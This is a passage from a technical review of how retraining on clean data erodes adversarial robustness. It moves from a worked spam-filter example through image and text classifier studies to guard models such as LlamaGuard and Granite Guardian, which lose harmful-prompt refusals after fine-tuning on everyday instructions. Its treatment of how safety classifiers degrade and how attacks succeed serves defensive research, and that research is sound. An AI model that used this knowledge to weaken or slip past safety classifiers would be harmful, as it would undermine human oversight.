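The operator now retrains on a new spam message with features (0.1, 1), which barely mentions money but contains "free". The logistic loss for a margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. A gradient step of size 1 adds the message's features, multiplied by $1/(1+e^{m})$, to the weights. The new message starts with a margin of 0.4, so the multiplier is 0.40. The weight on the money feature rises by 0.04 and the weight on "free" rises by 0.40.

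| Clean steps on the new message | Weights | New message, clean margin | Old message, clean margin | Old message, attacked margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.00, 0.20) | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | (2.04, 0.60) | 0.81 | 1.62 | 0.42 |
| 2 | (2.07, 0.91) | 1.12 | 1.95 | 0.13 |
| 3 | (2.10, 1.16) | 1.37 | 2.20 | −0.11 |

After three steps the attacked message gets through. An operator who watched only clean performance would have seen steady improvement on both messages.

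The expansion predicts that the first step will raise the old adversarial loss by 0.134, which matches the actual rise. Of this, 0.118 comes from the conflict between the gradients and 0.016 from curvature. The gradients conflict because the attacked old message, (0.5, −1), and the new message, (0.1, 1), have opposite values of feature 2, and feature 1 is too small in the new message to offset this. If feature 1 had been above 2 in the new message, the same kind of step would have raised the attacked margin. An adversarial step, which trains on the new message with "free" removed, would have lowered the weight on "free" instead of raising it.

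Some of the damage would have happened without new data, since three clean steps on the old message alone lower its attacked margin from 0.80 to 0.37. Training on the new message does more harm because the filter gives its correct label a lower probability, which makes the steps larger, and because a smaller share of each step goes to the robust feature. Adversarial training also never protected the new message, whose attacked margin was exactly 0 before retraining (a transfer failure) and −0.95 afterwards.

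### Why new data often rewards fragile cues

The example depends on a new message with a strong fragile cue and a weak robust one. The reasons to expect retraining data to look like this are arguments, not measurements.

Spam comes in campaigns. If one campaign supplies most of June's spam, the word "airdrop" may appear in nearly all of it and in almost no legitimate mail. A filter trained on June's mail can then classify nearly all of it correctly from that one word. This leaves little training loss to make the filter learn features that an attacker would find harder to change.

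Small samples also produce false cues. If half the messages in a sample are spam, a word that is unrelated to spam and appears in five messages has a 1 in 32 chance of appearing only in spam. Among a thousand such words, about 31 will look like perfect signs of spam. Clean training can put weight on all of them, and an attacker can remove any of them without making the spam less effective. More data reduces the problem, but an operator who updates the filter every week has only a week's messages to train on.

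Operators often retrain on messages that the current filter missed, which can reduce robustness further. If the filter relies mainly on robust features, those features will tend to be weak in the messages it missed. These messages also have the highest loss, so they produce the largest weight updates.

Khan and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the features in the training data affect forgetting. They altered the images in a dataset to keep the features that a continually trained model relied on, then trained new models on the classes in sequence. With two tasks and no protection against forgetting, the average final accuracy on clean data was 51.5%, compared with 45.3% for models trained on the original images. But they did not test these models under attack, so the result concerns ordinary forgetting rather than loss of robustness.

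Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *AutoLoRa*, compared the clean and adversarial gradients directly. They took adversarially trained image classifiers and fine-tuned them for a new task on clean and attacked images together. At each stage they computed the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was very low, and they describe the directions as orthogonal and even conflicting. A second training method had somewhat higher similarity and higher accuracy under attack, but two methods are too few to establish a cause. Both gradients came from the same pictures, so the study does not show how much more they would conflict when the clean data is new.

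### Steep directions in the loss

If the gradients are close to unrelated, the curvature term matters more. This term would do little harm if the update were in a random direction, because a trained network's loss curves steeply in only a tiny fraction of directions, and a random update would almost entirely miss them.

However, updates are far from random. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on one task, computed the Hessian of that task's loss, and then began ordinary training on a second task. Nearly 10% of the update's squared length lay in the steepest 0.06% of directions, whereas a random update would put only about 0.06% there.

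To measure the effect, they split forgetting at a minimum of the old loss into three factors:

$$\text{forgetting}\;\approx\;\tfrac{1}{2}\;\alpha\;\|\Delta\theta\|^2\;\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{n}$$

Here $\|\Delta\theta\|$ is the distance the weights moved, $n$ is the number of weights, and $\mathrm{tr}(H)/n$ is the average curvature over all directions. The alignment $\alpha$ is 1 for a random update. In these experiments it was around 1,000, so training on the new task damaged the old task roughly a thousand times as much as random changes of the same size would have.

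The alignment also appeared when the old task was classifying photographs and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similar data cannot fully explain it. Peng and colleagues trace it to the old weights. Training on the first task leaves layers that pass on a few kinds of signal strongly and suppress the rest. The old task's steep directions and the new task's gradients both depend on those layers, which confine them to the same small set of directions. A single-layer network does not have this problem, so the damage in the spam example comes from the data alone, while in deep networks the old weights add to it.

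The proof covers only linear networks and the first step of retraining. More importantly for robustness, Peng and colleagues measured the ordinary loss on the old task, not the adversarial loss. The same layers process attacked inputs, so a similar alignment is likely, but the size of the effect on robustness is unknown.

It could well be larger, because adversarial training tends to produce a loss that curves more sharply. Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021) prove this for linear models of the same type as the spam filter in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, and find that larger attacks in training sharpen the loss further. In the spam example, the loss on the attacked old message starts with about 20% more curvature in its steepest direction than the loss on the clean one. For deep networks, *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) notes that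 standard adversarial training often ends in sharp minima.

Sharpness varies between layers, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this to predict where clean training reduces robustness in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*. For each layer of an adversarially trained image classifier, they estimated how far the adversarial loss could rise if the layer's weights changed by at most 10% of their overall size. They then fine-tuned single layers on clean images from the original data set. Clean accuracy rose whichever layer they fine-tuned, but the model stayed robust only when they fine-tuned the layer with the smallest estimated rise in loss.

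The model had already trained on these pictures, so removing the attacks from training was enough to reduce its robustness. In one case, however, the clean and adversarial objectives were aligned. When Zhu and colleagues moved the least sensitive layer only part of the way towards its fine-tuned weights, accuracy under attack rose by about 0.3 points.

### Clean retraining of robust image classifiers

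The most direct tests of clean retraining come from image classifiers. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They then retrained it on clean images from CIFAR-10, which has ten different classes. They attacked the retrained network on CIFAR-10 using projected gradient descent, which takes 20 small steps to raise the loss and changes each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

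One version froze every layer except the last. The others trained all the weights but penalized changes to the features passed to the last layer. Weakening the penalty makes the training more like ordinary fine-tuning. The attack success rates below are calculated from the accuracies.

| Retraining on clean CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
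| Last layer only | 72.05% | 17.70% | 75% |
| All layers, penalty 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% | 78% |
| All layers, penalty 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% | 81% |
| All layers, penalty 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% | 95% |
| All layers, penalty 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% | 99% |

When the penalty was close to zero, clean accuracy was 17 points higher than with frozen layers, but robustness was nearly gone. This matches the spam example, in which the clean margins improved as the attacked margin fell. The loss was uneven, though, because accuracy under attack hardly changed during the first seven-point rise in clean accuracy, and most of the robustness disappeared over the next seven points.

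Shafahi and colleagues attacked the retrained networks on the new pictures, from CIFAR-10, but not on the old ones, from CIFAR-100, so their experiment doesn't quite measure forgetting as the previous section defines it. Their results show that the network had robust features useful on CIFAR-10 and that clean training destroyed them. Those features probably no longer protect the CIFAR-100 pictures either, but nobody tested this.

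Shafahi and colleagues also retrained the CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-100 images, which comes close to the control experiment that Omar and Mohaisen's study lacked. With a penalty of only 0.00001, clean accuracy rose from 59.87% to 61.53% and accuracy under attack fell from 22.76% to 21.83%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack dropped to 4.70% even with a penalty a hundred times stronger. This suggests that the new data caused most of the loss in robustness. The network probably already fitted its old training images well, so clean training on them produced small gradients and changed the weights very little. The comparison is imperfect because the CIFAR-10 version also had to learn a new last layer.

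Robustness also depends on which layers change. In another experiment on the original data, Shafahi and colleagues reset the last few blocks of layers to random weights and retrained them on clean images. Robustness held when they reset only the blocks nearest the output, but fell suddenly when they reset more. This result is hard to interpret because resetting the blocks erases their robust weights before clean training begins.

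In *CARTL*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) avoided that problem by copying the robust network and fine-tuning more and more of its layers from their existing weights. They moved one network from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and another from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers. As they unfroze more layers, clean accuracy kept rising. Accuracy under attack rose at first, because the networks were getting better at the new task, then fell to almost zero. They also attacked only the new data.

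### Attacks on the old data

Other image studies do go back to the old data, but they change the training differently. In incremental learning, a network learns a few classes at a time and must still recognize the earlier ones. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, gave an early account of robustness forgetting in this setting. They trained a network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in five stages, with adversarial training at every stage and a store of 2,000 old images. After the last stage, its accuracy across all classes was 36.8% under projected gradient descent and 16.7% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. These final scores do not show how much robustness the network lost over the five stages.

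Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, measured accuracy under attack on each group of classes just after the network had learned it and again at the end of training. Without stored images, accuracy under attack fell by an average of 72 points on CIFAR-10 and 40 points on CIFAR-100. These drops do not measure lost robustness alone, because the network also lost the ability to classify clean images from earlier classes. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy ended at 19%, about what it would score if it recognised only the last two of the ten classes.

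Storing 2,000 old pictures raised final clean accuracy to 53% but accuracy under attack only from 16% to 24%. This does not necessarily show that robustness is harder to keep than recognition. These figures imply an attack success rate of 54%, compared with the 47% implied by Shafahi and colleagues' results for a larger network adversarially trained on all ten classes at once. Much of the 72-point drop therefore probably reflects forgotten classes and the change from two possible answers to ten.

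In *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024) reduced this confusion in two of their four tests by giving each task its own output layer, so that new classes did not compete with old ones. They trained networks on ten tasks in turn, applied a defence to every task, and attacked the earlier tasks as training progressed. Robustness on those tasks still declined quickly, and several standard methods for preventing ordinary forgetting barely helped. Gradient projection, which restricts the direction of each update, slowed the loss. Their attacks were somewhat weaker than usual in such research, so stronger attacks might have exposed larger losses.

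Ru's and Cho's groups both looked for the cause in how the network responds to small changes in its input. A robust classifier's loss is normally flat, meaning that a slight change to a picture hardly affects it. Ru and colleagues found that the network's sensitivity to each pixel of the first task's pictures drifted further from its original pattern as it was trained on new tasks. Cho and colleagues found similar changes with every standard method they tried and call the effect flatness forgetting.

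To test for this flatness, Cho and colleagues vary the picture and keep the weights fixed, while the curvature $H$ in the training-step formula describes what happens when the weights change and the data stays the same. Adversarial training pushes a classifier towards being flat in its inputs but steep in its weights, and that steepness could explain how retraining destroys the flatness in the inputs.

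Cho and colleagues tested whether flatness matters by adding a term to the training loss that keeps the difference between the network's outputs for clean and attacked pictures close to what it was before. On CIFAR-10 without stored pictures, accuracy under attack on earlier classes then fell by 22 points instead of 28. Clean accuracy also rose by three points, so the improvement may come partly from better recognition.

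A model can also lose robustness during continued adversarial training on the same data. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares the most robust snapshot from an adversarial training run with the last one. On 10.2% of all test pictures, the most robust snapshot was correct under attack and the last was wrong. With a second form of adversarial training, the share was 7.3%. The paper's explanation is that the network had begun to memorise noise in its training pictures, which left clean predictions intact but made them easier to overturn. These percentages count only losses, and some other pictures may have become harder to attack. Still, a test of clean retraining should start from the most robust snapshot, not one that has already begun to decline.

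### From images to text

The expansion applies unchanged to text classifiers because it describes how the loss varies with the weights, which are real numbers even when the inputs are words. It holds whether the attacker shifts pixels or picks synonyms, as long as the training step can raise or lower the loss on the worst edit.

The image experiments give only a very wide range for how much robustness a spam filter would lose in an ordinary update. Most of them gave the network new classes to learn, while a spam filter keeps the same two labels. An ordinary update is therefore a milder change than moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, but a harsher one than more training on the same pictures. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, moving to CIFAR-10 removed nearly all the robustness, while more training on the same pictures removed less than a point.

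Text classifiers also usually start from a pretrained language model. *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that adversarial fine-tuning moves the weights steadily away from that starting point. Some classifiers have little robustness to lose. Jin and colleagues' film-review classifier, for example, had gained only seven points from adversarial training.

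Fine-tuning typically uses small steps and few passes over the data, which limits how far the weights can move. Training only the classification head moves them even less, and the image results suggest that this is the safest kind of clean retraining. But a frozen language model may not represent "airdrop" in a way that helps the head recognise new spam. The operator would then have to retrain the deeper layers, and the image classifiers lost their robustness when those layers were retrained.

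## How much robustness changes when text classifiers are fine-tuned again

The evidence is less direct for text classifiers than for image classifiers. Researchers have measured how vulnerable text classifiers become after a second round of fine-tuning, but most of those classifiers had no known adversarial training and so had little robustness to lose.

### Fine-tuning chains on Hugging Face

Many developers build a classifier by fine-tuning one that somebody else has already fine-tuned. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosts thousands of classifiers built this way. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 45,688 text classifiers from the site and looked for each one's upstream model, the model its developers had started from. Where developers hadn't listed the upstream model,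 the researchers used ChatGPT to extract its name from the classifier's description. ChatGPT was right in 97 of the 100 cases they checked by hand.

About 65% of the classifiers had an upstream model. Qin and colleagues then kept only pairs whose developers had declared the training data for both models, and whose models each had at least 30 downloads a month. The ten remaining pairs contain only 18 models, because three pairs start from FinBERT, a classifier of financial sentiment.

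Qin and colleagues attacked every model with six methods. Two change characters, two replace words (one is TextFooler), one paraphrases sentences, and one uses a neural network to generate altered texts. They applied the attacks to 100 examples from each of four collections of English film and product reviews. For each pair of upstream and downstream models, they averaged the success rate of attacks on each model over all 24 combinations of method and collection, then subtracted the upstream model's average from the downstream model's.

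Eight of the ten pairs use BERT or a close relative. In all eight, the downstream model was easier to attack, with an attack success rate 16.84 points higher on average. The other two pairs use Electra, a language model pretrained differently, and in both the downstream model was harder to attack. The paper also reports an overall average rise of 12.60 points. If that figure covers all ten pairs, the attack success rate against the Electra models fell by about 4.4 points on average.

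Qin and colleagues attribute the Electra result to pretraining, in which one network replaces some of the words in a sentence and a second network tries to identify the replacements. Since many attacks also replace words, this could teach the model to resist them. But the upstream and downstream models in a pair inherit the same pretraining, so it could explain why Electra models are robust in general, but not why they became more robust after a second round of fine-tuning. Two pairs are also too few to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data. In one pair, judging by their names, both models detect signs of suicidal thoughts, so the task hardly changed.

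Task changes may also explain the largest rises. Judging by the model names, the pair that rose by more than 30 points went from detecting hate speech in English tweets to detecting harassment in Spanish ones, and the pair that rose by more than 35 went from financial sentiment to environmental, social and governance topics. A model that sorts text by those topics has no correct answer for a film review, and Qin and colleagues do not explain how they counted errors for such a model. If they compared its output with the review's sentiment label, the output could count as an error before anyone altered the text.

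The same problem affects other pairs to a lesser degree, because some of the models appear to be for Chinese or Japanese text. The FinBERT pairs also share one upstream score, so if FinBERT did unusually well on these reviews, three of the eight rises would be too large. An operator who retrains a spam filter on newer spam, with the same labels and language, can probably expect a smaller change than 16.84 points.

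Qin and colleagues also measured how often texts that had fooled an upstream model went on to fool the downstream one. They report 78.57% in their results section but 71.3% in their introduction, and they don't explain the difference. Even the higher figure is only about 20 points above the downstream models' ordinary attack success rate of 58.24%.

The average attack success rate rose 12.60 points to 58.24% downstream, so the upstream rate was about 46%. As a rough estimate from these averages, attacks on about 36 of every 100 texts succeeded against both models, 10 succeeded against only the upstream model, and 22 succeeded against only the downstream one. The second round of fine-tuning seems to have repaired some weaknesses while creating about twice as many new ones. The estimate treats averages over different models and attacks as if they came from one pool, so only the general pattern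 is reliable.

### Starting from an earlier task or from the pretrained model

Turbal, Mazur and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*. They used three data sets, on hate speech, political bias and gender bias, each with texts to be classified as biased or not. They fine-tuned one copy of each language model on 600 examples of a target task, and another copy on 12,000 examples of a different task and then on the same 600. They then attacked both copies on the target task with TextFooler and A2T.

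This design is relevant to whether operators should, at each update, continue from the old snapshot or go back to the pretrained model. It doesn't measure forgetting, because the models are never retested on the first task. Three targets, two possible first tasks and two attacks give 12 comparisons for each of the ten language models.

Turbal and colleagues trained the three largest models with LoRA, a common adapter made of small matrices. The average changes below are calculated from the reported attack success rates.

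| Model | Weights | Training | Comparisons in which attack success rose | Average change in attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | Full | 11 of 12 | +6.4 points |
| BERT-large | 340 million | Full | 9 of 12 | +1.6 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | Full | 12 of 12 | +7.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | Full | 8 of 12 | +4.1 |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | Full | 10 of 12 | +4.9 |
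| GPT-2-medium | 345 million | Full | 11 of 12 | +4.8 |
| GPT-2-large | 762 million | Full | 6 of 12 | +0.6 |
| GPT-2-xl | 1.5 billion | LoRA | 9 of 12 | +2.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 2 billion | LoRA | 7 of 12 | +0.6 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | LoRA | 5 of 12 | −1.2 |

Training on a first task made the model easier to attack in 67 of 84 comparisons (80%) with full fine-tuning and 21 of 36 (58%) with LoRA. The comparisons are not independent, because both first tasks share a baseline for each target and attack, so an unusually robust baseline would make both look harmful.

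Accuracy under attack often fell without a matching drop in clean accuracy. When BERT was trained on another task first, its clean accuracy on the gender bias task rose from 76.8% to 77.8%, but its accuracy under attack fell from 43.3% to 34.4%. Across the seven fully fine-tuned models, accuracy under attack fell in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and target task.

The percentages in the paper's text are relative changes, which look larger than changes in percentage points. The text also reports a 20.4% rise in attack success for GPT-2 on hate speech, but the paper's table shows that rise on gender bias, where the rate went from 39.7% to 47.8%. On hate speech, the rate rose only from 46.3% to 47.2%.

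The LoRA results varied widely by task. On political bias, training on an earlier task lowered the attack success rate from 59.1% to 51.3% for Phi-2 and from 67.7% to 58.7% for Gemma. Accuracy under attack rose for both models, so the improvement was not just a side effect of lower clean accuracy. But on hate speech, Gemma's attack success rate rose from 42.6% to 49.9%. The two political bias baselines were also the highest in the experiment, and unusually bad scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, so part of the improvement may be chance.

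If the matrices that LoRA adds are trained on one task and then another, the second round of training can overwrite what they learned in the first. Turbal and colleagues suggest that forgetting matters less with LoRA because these matrices start out random and contain nothing to forget, but that is true only of matrices that have not yet been trained.

### A sequence in which attack success fell

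In another experiment in the same paper, Turbal and colleagues trained BERT on hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias. They attacked it on each task just after it had learned that task, and again at the end of the sequence. In one version, adversarial examples made up 10% of the training data at every stage. The hate speech results under the A2T attack seem to contradict the idea that retraining erodes robustness.

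| Training | When tested on hate speech | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | After the first task | 78.07% | 54.26% | 30.61% |
| Ordinary | After all three tasks | 69.94% | 55.04% | 21.55% |
| 10% adversarial examples | After the first task | 75.80% | 50.25% | 33.92% |
| 10% adversarial examples | After all three tasks | 69.78% | 52.51% | 25.30% |

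The attack success rate fell by about nine points in both versions, but clean accuracy fell too, and that alone can lower the attack success rate. Texts that the classifier only just gets right are easy to attack, and they are also among the first it gets wrong when retraining moves the decision boundary. The attack success rate only counts texts that the classifier gets right before they are altered, so these texts drop out, and those that remain are on average harder to attack.

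Suppose there are 1,000 hate speech texts. The version trained with adversarial examples first gets 758 right, and the attack overturns about 257 of those. After two more tasks, it gets about 698 right, 60 fewer. If all 60 came from the 257 that the attack could already overturn, 197 successful attacks would remain out of 698, or 28.2%. That would account for nearly six points of the fall in the attack's success rate, even if none of the remaining texts had become harder to attack. For ordinary training, the same calculation gives 22.5%, close to the measured 21.55%.

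Accuracy under attack doesn't have this problem, because a text that the attack could already overturn counts as a failure before and after further training. By that measure, BERT gained 0.8 points on hate speech with ordinary training and 2.3 points with adversarial examples. The gender bias task gives a sense of the noise, since BERT had no further training between its two tests there, yet its accuracy under attack fell by 3.0 points in the ordinary version and rose by 1.9 in the adversarially trained version. The safest reading is that accuracy under attack on hate speech stayed about the same.

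This is evidence that further training doesn't always make a classifier easier to attack on old data. It is much weaker evidence about robustness gained from adversarial training, because the BERT model trained on adversarial examples had gained none on hate speech and started out four points worse under attack than the ordinary one. The later stages also included adversarial examples, so the experiment doesn't show what retraining on clean data alone would have done.

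At least some of the figures in the paper's appendix also cannot be real test results. BERT-large's accuracy under A2T with ordinary training is exactly 7.34 points higher than BERT's in all six measurements, and BERT's accuracy under TextFooler is exactly 23.83 points below its accuracy under A2T in all six. Independent measurements would not differ by a constant to two decimal places. The sequence is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

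### The closest recent experiment

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have continued training an adversarially trained text classifier on clean data and then attacked it again on the old data. The closest is in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used LoRA to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, on six tasks in turn. Four were classification tasks (anger in tweets, emotions, news topics, and whether one sentence follows from another), and two involved writing summaries and headlines.

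When a model learned a sequence of tasks with ordinary training, its scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 2.11 points on clean inputs and 7.52 points under attack between learning each task and finishing the sequence. When Liu and colleagues added worst-case disturbances to some of the embeddings at every stage, the scores fell by 1.05 and 1.68 points. These figures are averages over three random seeds. The benefit was smaller in a test with a different task order and a single embedding attack, where scores under attack fell by 4.45 points instead of 7.89.

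Even without adversarial training, the model lost more accuracy under attack than on clean inputs. In Turbal and colleagues' sequence, by contrast, clean accuracy fell while accuracy under attack held steady. The tasks may explain part of the difference. Turbal and colleagues asked the same kind of yes-or-no question about bias at every stage, so later stages trained much the same skill. Liu and colleagues changed the labels at each stage and ended with tasks that have no labels.

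The attacks also differ. Four of the five that Liu and colleagues used perturb the embeddings directly, and only one changes words and spelling. When they checked perturbations of the size used in training, every perturbed embedding was still closest to its original word, so an attacker who can only type text could not produce such inputs. The reported scores average all five attacks and combine classification accuracy with a measure of summary quality, so they don't measure accuracy lost under a word-level attack.

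Liu and colleagues also perturbed the embeddings either at every stage or not at all, so their experiment doesn't cover an operator who uses adversarial training once and then retrains on clean data for a year.

### What affects the size and direction of the change

The similarity between the old and new data probably matters most. This fits the large rises in Qin and colleagues' pairs where the task or language changed, and the image results, in which retraining on new classes did far more damage than retraining on the same pictures. The appendix to Turbal and colleagues' paper has a cleaner comparison, because only the first task varies.

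The attack success rate on gender bias, averaged over all ten models and both attacks, was 48.0% with no earlier task, 49.9% after fine-tuning on hate speech and 54.0% after fine-tuning on political bias. Attacks succeeded more often after political bias than after hate speech in 18 of 20 comparisons. Hate speech is plausibly more similar to gender bias than political bias is, since hate speech and gender bias both often involve insults aimed at a group of people, but Turbal and colleagues did not measure similarity. Some other property of the political bias data, such as noisier labels, could have caused the difference.

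Within each family, larger models generally changed less. Among fully fine-tuned models, the average rise shrank from 6.4 to 1.6 points for BERT, from 7.6 to 4.1 for RoBERTa, and from 4.9 to 0.6 for GPT-2, although GPT-2-medium was no better than the smallest GPT-2. Howe and colleagues found that, after adversarial training, larger classifiers also resisted attacks better as the attacker used more compute. They scaled the amount of adversarial training to each model's pretraining compute, so the larger models received more of it. Neither result shows that a large model keeps more of its adversarial robustness when developers retrain it on clean data.

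The case for adapters is weaker than the table suggests. Turbal and colleagues used LoRA only on their three largest models, so size and training method changed together. In the only model family trained both ways, GPT-2-xl became more vulnerable with LoRA than the smaller GPT-2-large did with full fine-tuning. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, cite an evaluation by More (2025) in which LoRA-type training resisted adversarial changes better than full fine-tuning. But in their own tests, three adapter-type methods trained on unaltered questions from bank customers became much less accurate on questions with swapped words as the training set shrank, especially below 1,000 examples. Swapped words are a mild test, and these models did not start from a robust snapshot, but the result is still relevant because many routine updates involve few new examples.

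Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, compared methods more directly, though on image classifiers that had not been adversarially trained. They attacked each model repeatedly during fine-tuning. On one dataset of 256 object categories, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% by step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. Accuracy on clean images had reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. LoRA and another adapter method also lost robustness, though slightly more slowly than full fine-tuning.

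The length of training can therefore determine whether fine-tuning appears to raise or lower robustness. Li and colleagues' models were more robust at step 400 than before fine-tuning, but had lost most of that gain by the end of training. Turbal and colleagues trained on the target task for up to six passes and kept the snapshot with the best clean accuracy on validation data. If text classifiers follow a similar curve, that rule could select a snapshot after robustness has peaked.

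The evidence that architecture is the deciding factor is weaker. The Electra result is based on two pairs, and the smallest BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 models all became more vulnerable, by five to eight points, despite their different designs. An operator choosing a base model has better reason to prefer a larger one than to prefer Electra.

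## Safety classifiers after fine-tuning or a change of underlying model

Guard models are language models trained to classify users' messages to a chatbot, or its replies, as harmful or harmless. Fine-tuning a guard model changes its weights directly. Other safety classifiers are small layers that take a larger language model's internal activations as input. These can fail when a developer updates the larger model, even if the classifier itself stays the same.

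### Three guard models fine-tuned on harmless text

Companies sometimes adapt a guard model to a field such as medicine by fine-tuning it on ordinary text from that field. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) imitated this by training LoRA adapters for IBM's Granite Guardian, Meta's LlamaGuard and the open model WildGuard. They made three passes over 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with written answers. They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to sort its outputs into refusals, harmful answers and ambiguous text.

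They also recorded each model's hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer computes, at the last token of harmful and harmless prompts. One measure, class separation, is the distance between the average harmful and average harmless states, divided by the spread within the two groups. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), measures how well fine-tuning preserves the pattern of similarities between the prompts' hidden states. It is 1 if the pattern is unchanged and 0 if the patterns before and after fine-tuning are unrelated. The last row for each model below shows the results with a penalty that Hossain and colleagues designed to prevent the damage.

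| Guard model | Training | Refusals | Ambiguous outputs | Class separation | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | Original | 85% | 15% | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Granite Guardian | Alpaca | 0% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Granite Guardian | Alpaca with penalty | 75% | 20% | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| LlamaGuard | Original | 5% | 90% | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| LlamaGuard | Alpaca | 15% | 75% | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| LlamaGuard | Alpaca with penalty | 25% | 65% | 0.54 | 0.83 |
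| WildGuard | Original | 35% | 65% | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| WildGuard | Alpaca | 5% | 90% | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard | Alpaca with penalty | 20% | 80% | 1.08 | 0.86 |

Granite Guardian went from refusing 17 of the 20 prompts to refusing none, and WildGuard went from seven to one. Hossain and colleagues explain these drops with a specialization hypothesis, which holds that a guard model represents the distinction between harmful and harmless text in a few directions in its hidden states. This makes classification efficient, but fine-tuning can erase the distinction by disturbing those directions. As support, they cite earlier work in which refusal rates fell by about 55 percentage points in general chat models, compared with 85 in Granite Guardian.

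They also conclude that class separation and CKA predict a guard model's behaviour better than how far its hidden states have moved. The table gives little support for this. WildGuard's class separation rose while its refusals fell, and LlamaGuard's class separation fell while its refusals rose. CKA was 0.83 for both models, although their refusal rates moved in opposite directions.

### Lost safety or a lost output format

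The refusal rate is a poor measure of how well LlamaGuard classifies prompts. The model is built to reply "safe" or "unsafe", not to decline requests, so a keyword search for refusals will miss most of its correct answers. That probably explains why the original model appeared to refuse only one harmful prompt in 20. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard classified 72 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts as unsafe.

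Alpaca makes the problem worse because it trains a model to follow everyday instructions, not to judge whether prompts are harmful. A guard model trained on it may stop outputting verdicts even if it can still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. WildGuard's results fit this explanation, since most of its lost refusals became ambiguous text. The hidden-state measurements don't rule it out, because the table's figures come from the final layer at the last token of the prompt, just before the model generates its first output token. A new output format would change those states too.

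A lost format can't fully explain Granite Guardian's results, however. If the model had learned to answer instructions, it should have given fluent answers to at least some of the harmful prompts, but it gave none. The distance between its average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts also fell from 12.19 to 0.00, and the cosine similarity between the old and new states was 0.00. The zero distance is suspicious because harmful and harmless prompts use different words, so their averages should differ slightly even in a model with no representation of harm. Both zeros would appear if the final layer produced zeros for every prompt, or invalid numbers that the software recorded as zeros. A numerical failure is therefore at least as likely an explanation as the loss of a few fragile safety features.

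It would also undercut the main evidence for the specialization hypothesis. Hossain and colleagues report that 77% of the change in Granite Guardian's hidden states lay along the directions that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. But if the new states were all zero, the change was the original states with the sign reversed, and the 77% would describe the original model rather than what fine-tuning targets.

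In a second test of WildGuard, Hossain and colleagues ran prompts from four collections of harmful requests and had LlamaGuard judge the outputs. The share judged harmful rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. They call this share an attack success rate, but it differs from the measure used earlier for text classifiers because nobody searched for changes to the prompts that would fool WildGuard. It also measures whether the text WildGuard writes is harmful, not whether WildGuard labels harmful prompts as harmless, which is how a guard model fails at its job.

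A better test would compare the probabilities that the model assigns to verdict words such as "safe" and "unsafe" before and after fine-tuning. This would show whether the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts even if it no longer writes the verdict. The test should also include harmless prompts, because a guard model that labels every prompt unsafe would score 100% on harmful prompts alone.

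### A penalty on changes to hidden states

Hossain and colleagues' method, Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss when fine-tuning moves the hidden states along directions they consider important for safety:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\ell}\Big\|\hat F_\ell\odot U_\ell\big(h_\ell(x;\theta)-h_\ell(x;\theta_0)\big)\Big\|^2$$

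Here $h_\ell(x;\theta)$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ for prompt $x$, and $\theta_0$ is the original model weights. The prompts come from $D_{\text{safe}}$, a set of 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts with some repeats. For each prompt, the method subtracts the original hidden state from the current one. The matrix $U_\ell$ projects this difference onto 32 chosen directions, and $\odot$ multiplies each component by its own weight from $\hat F_\ell$. The method then sums the squares of the results, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this sum relative to the Alpaca loss.

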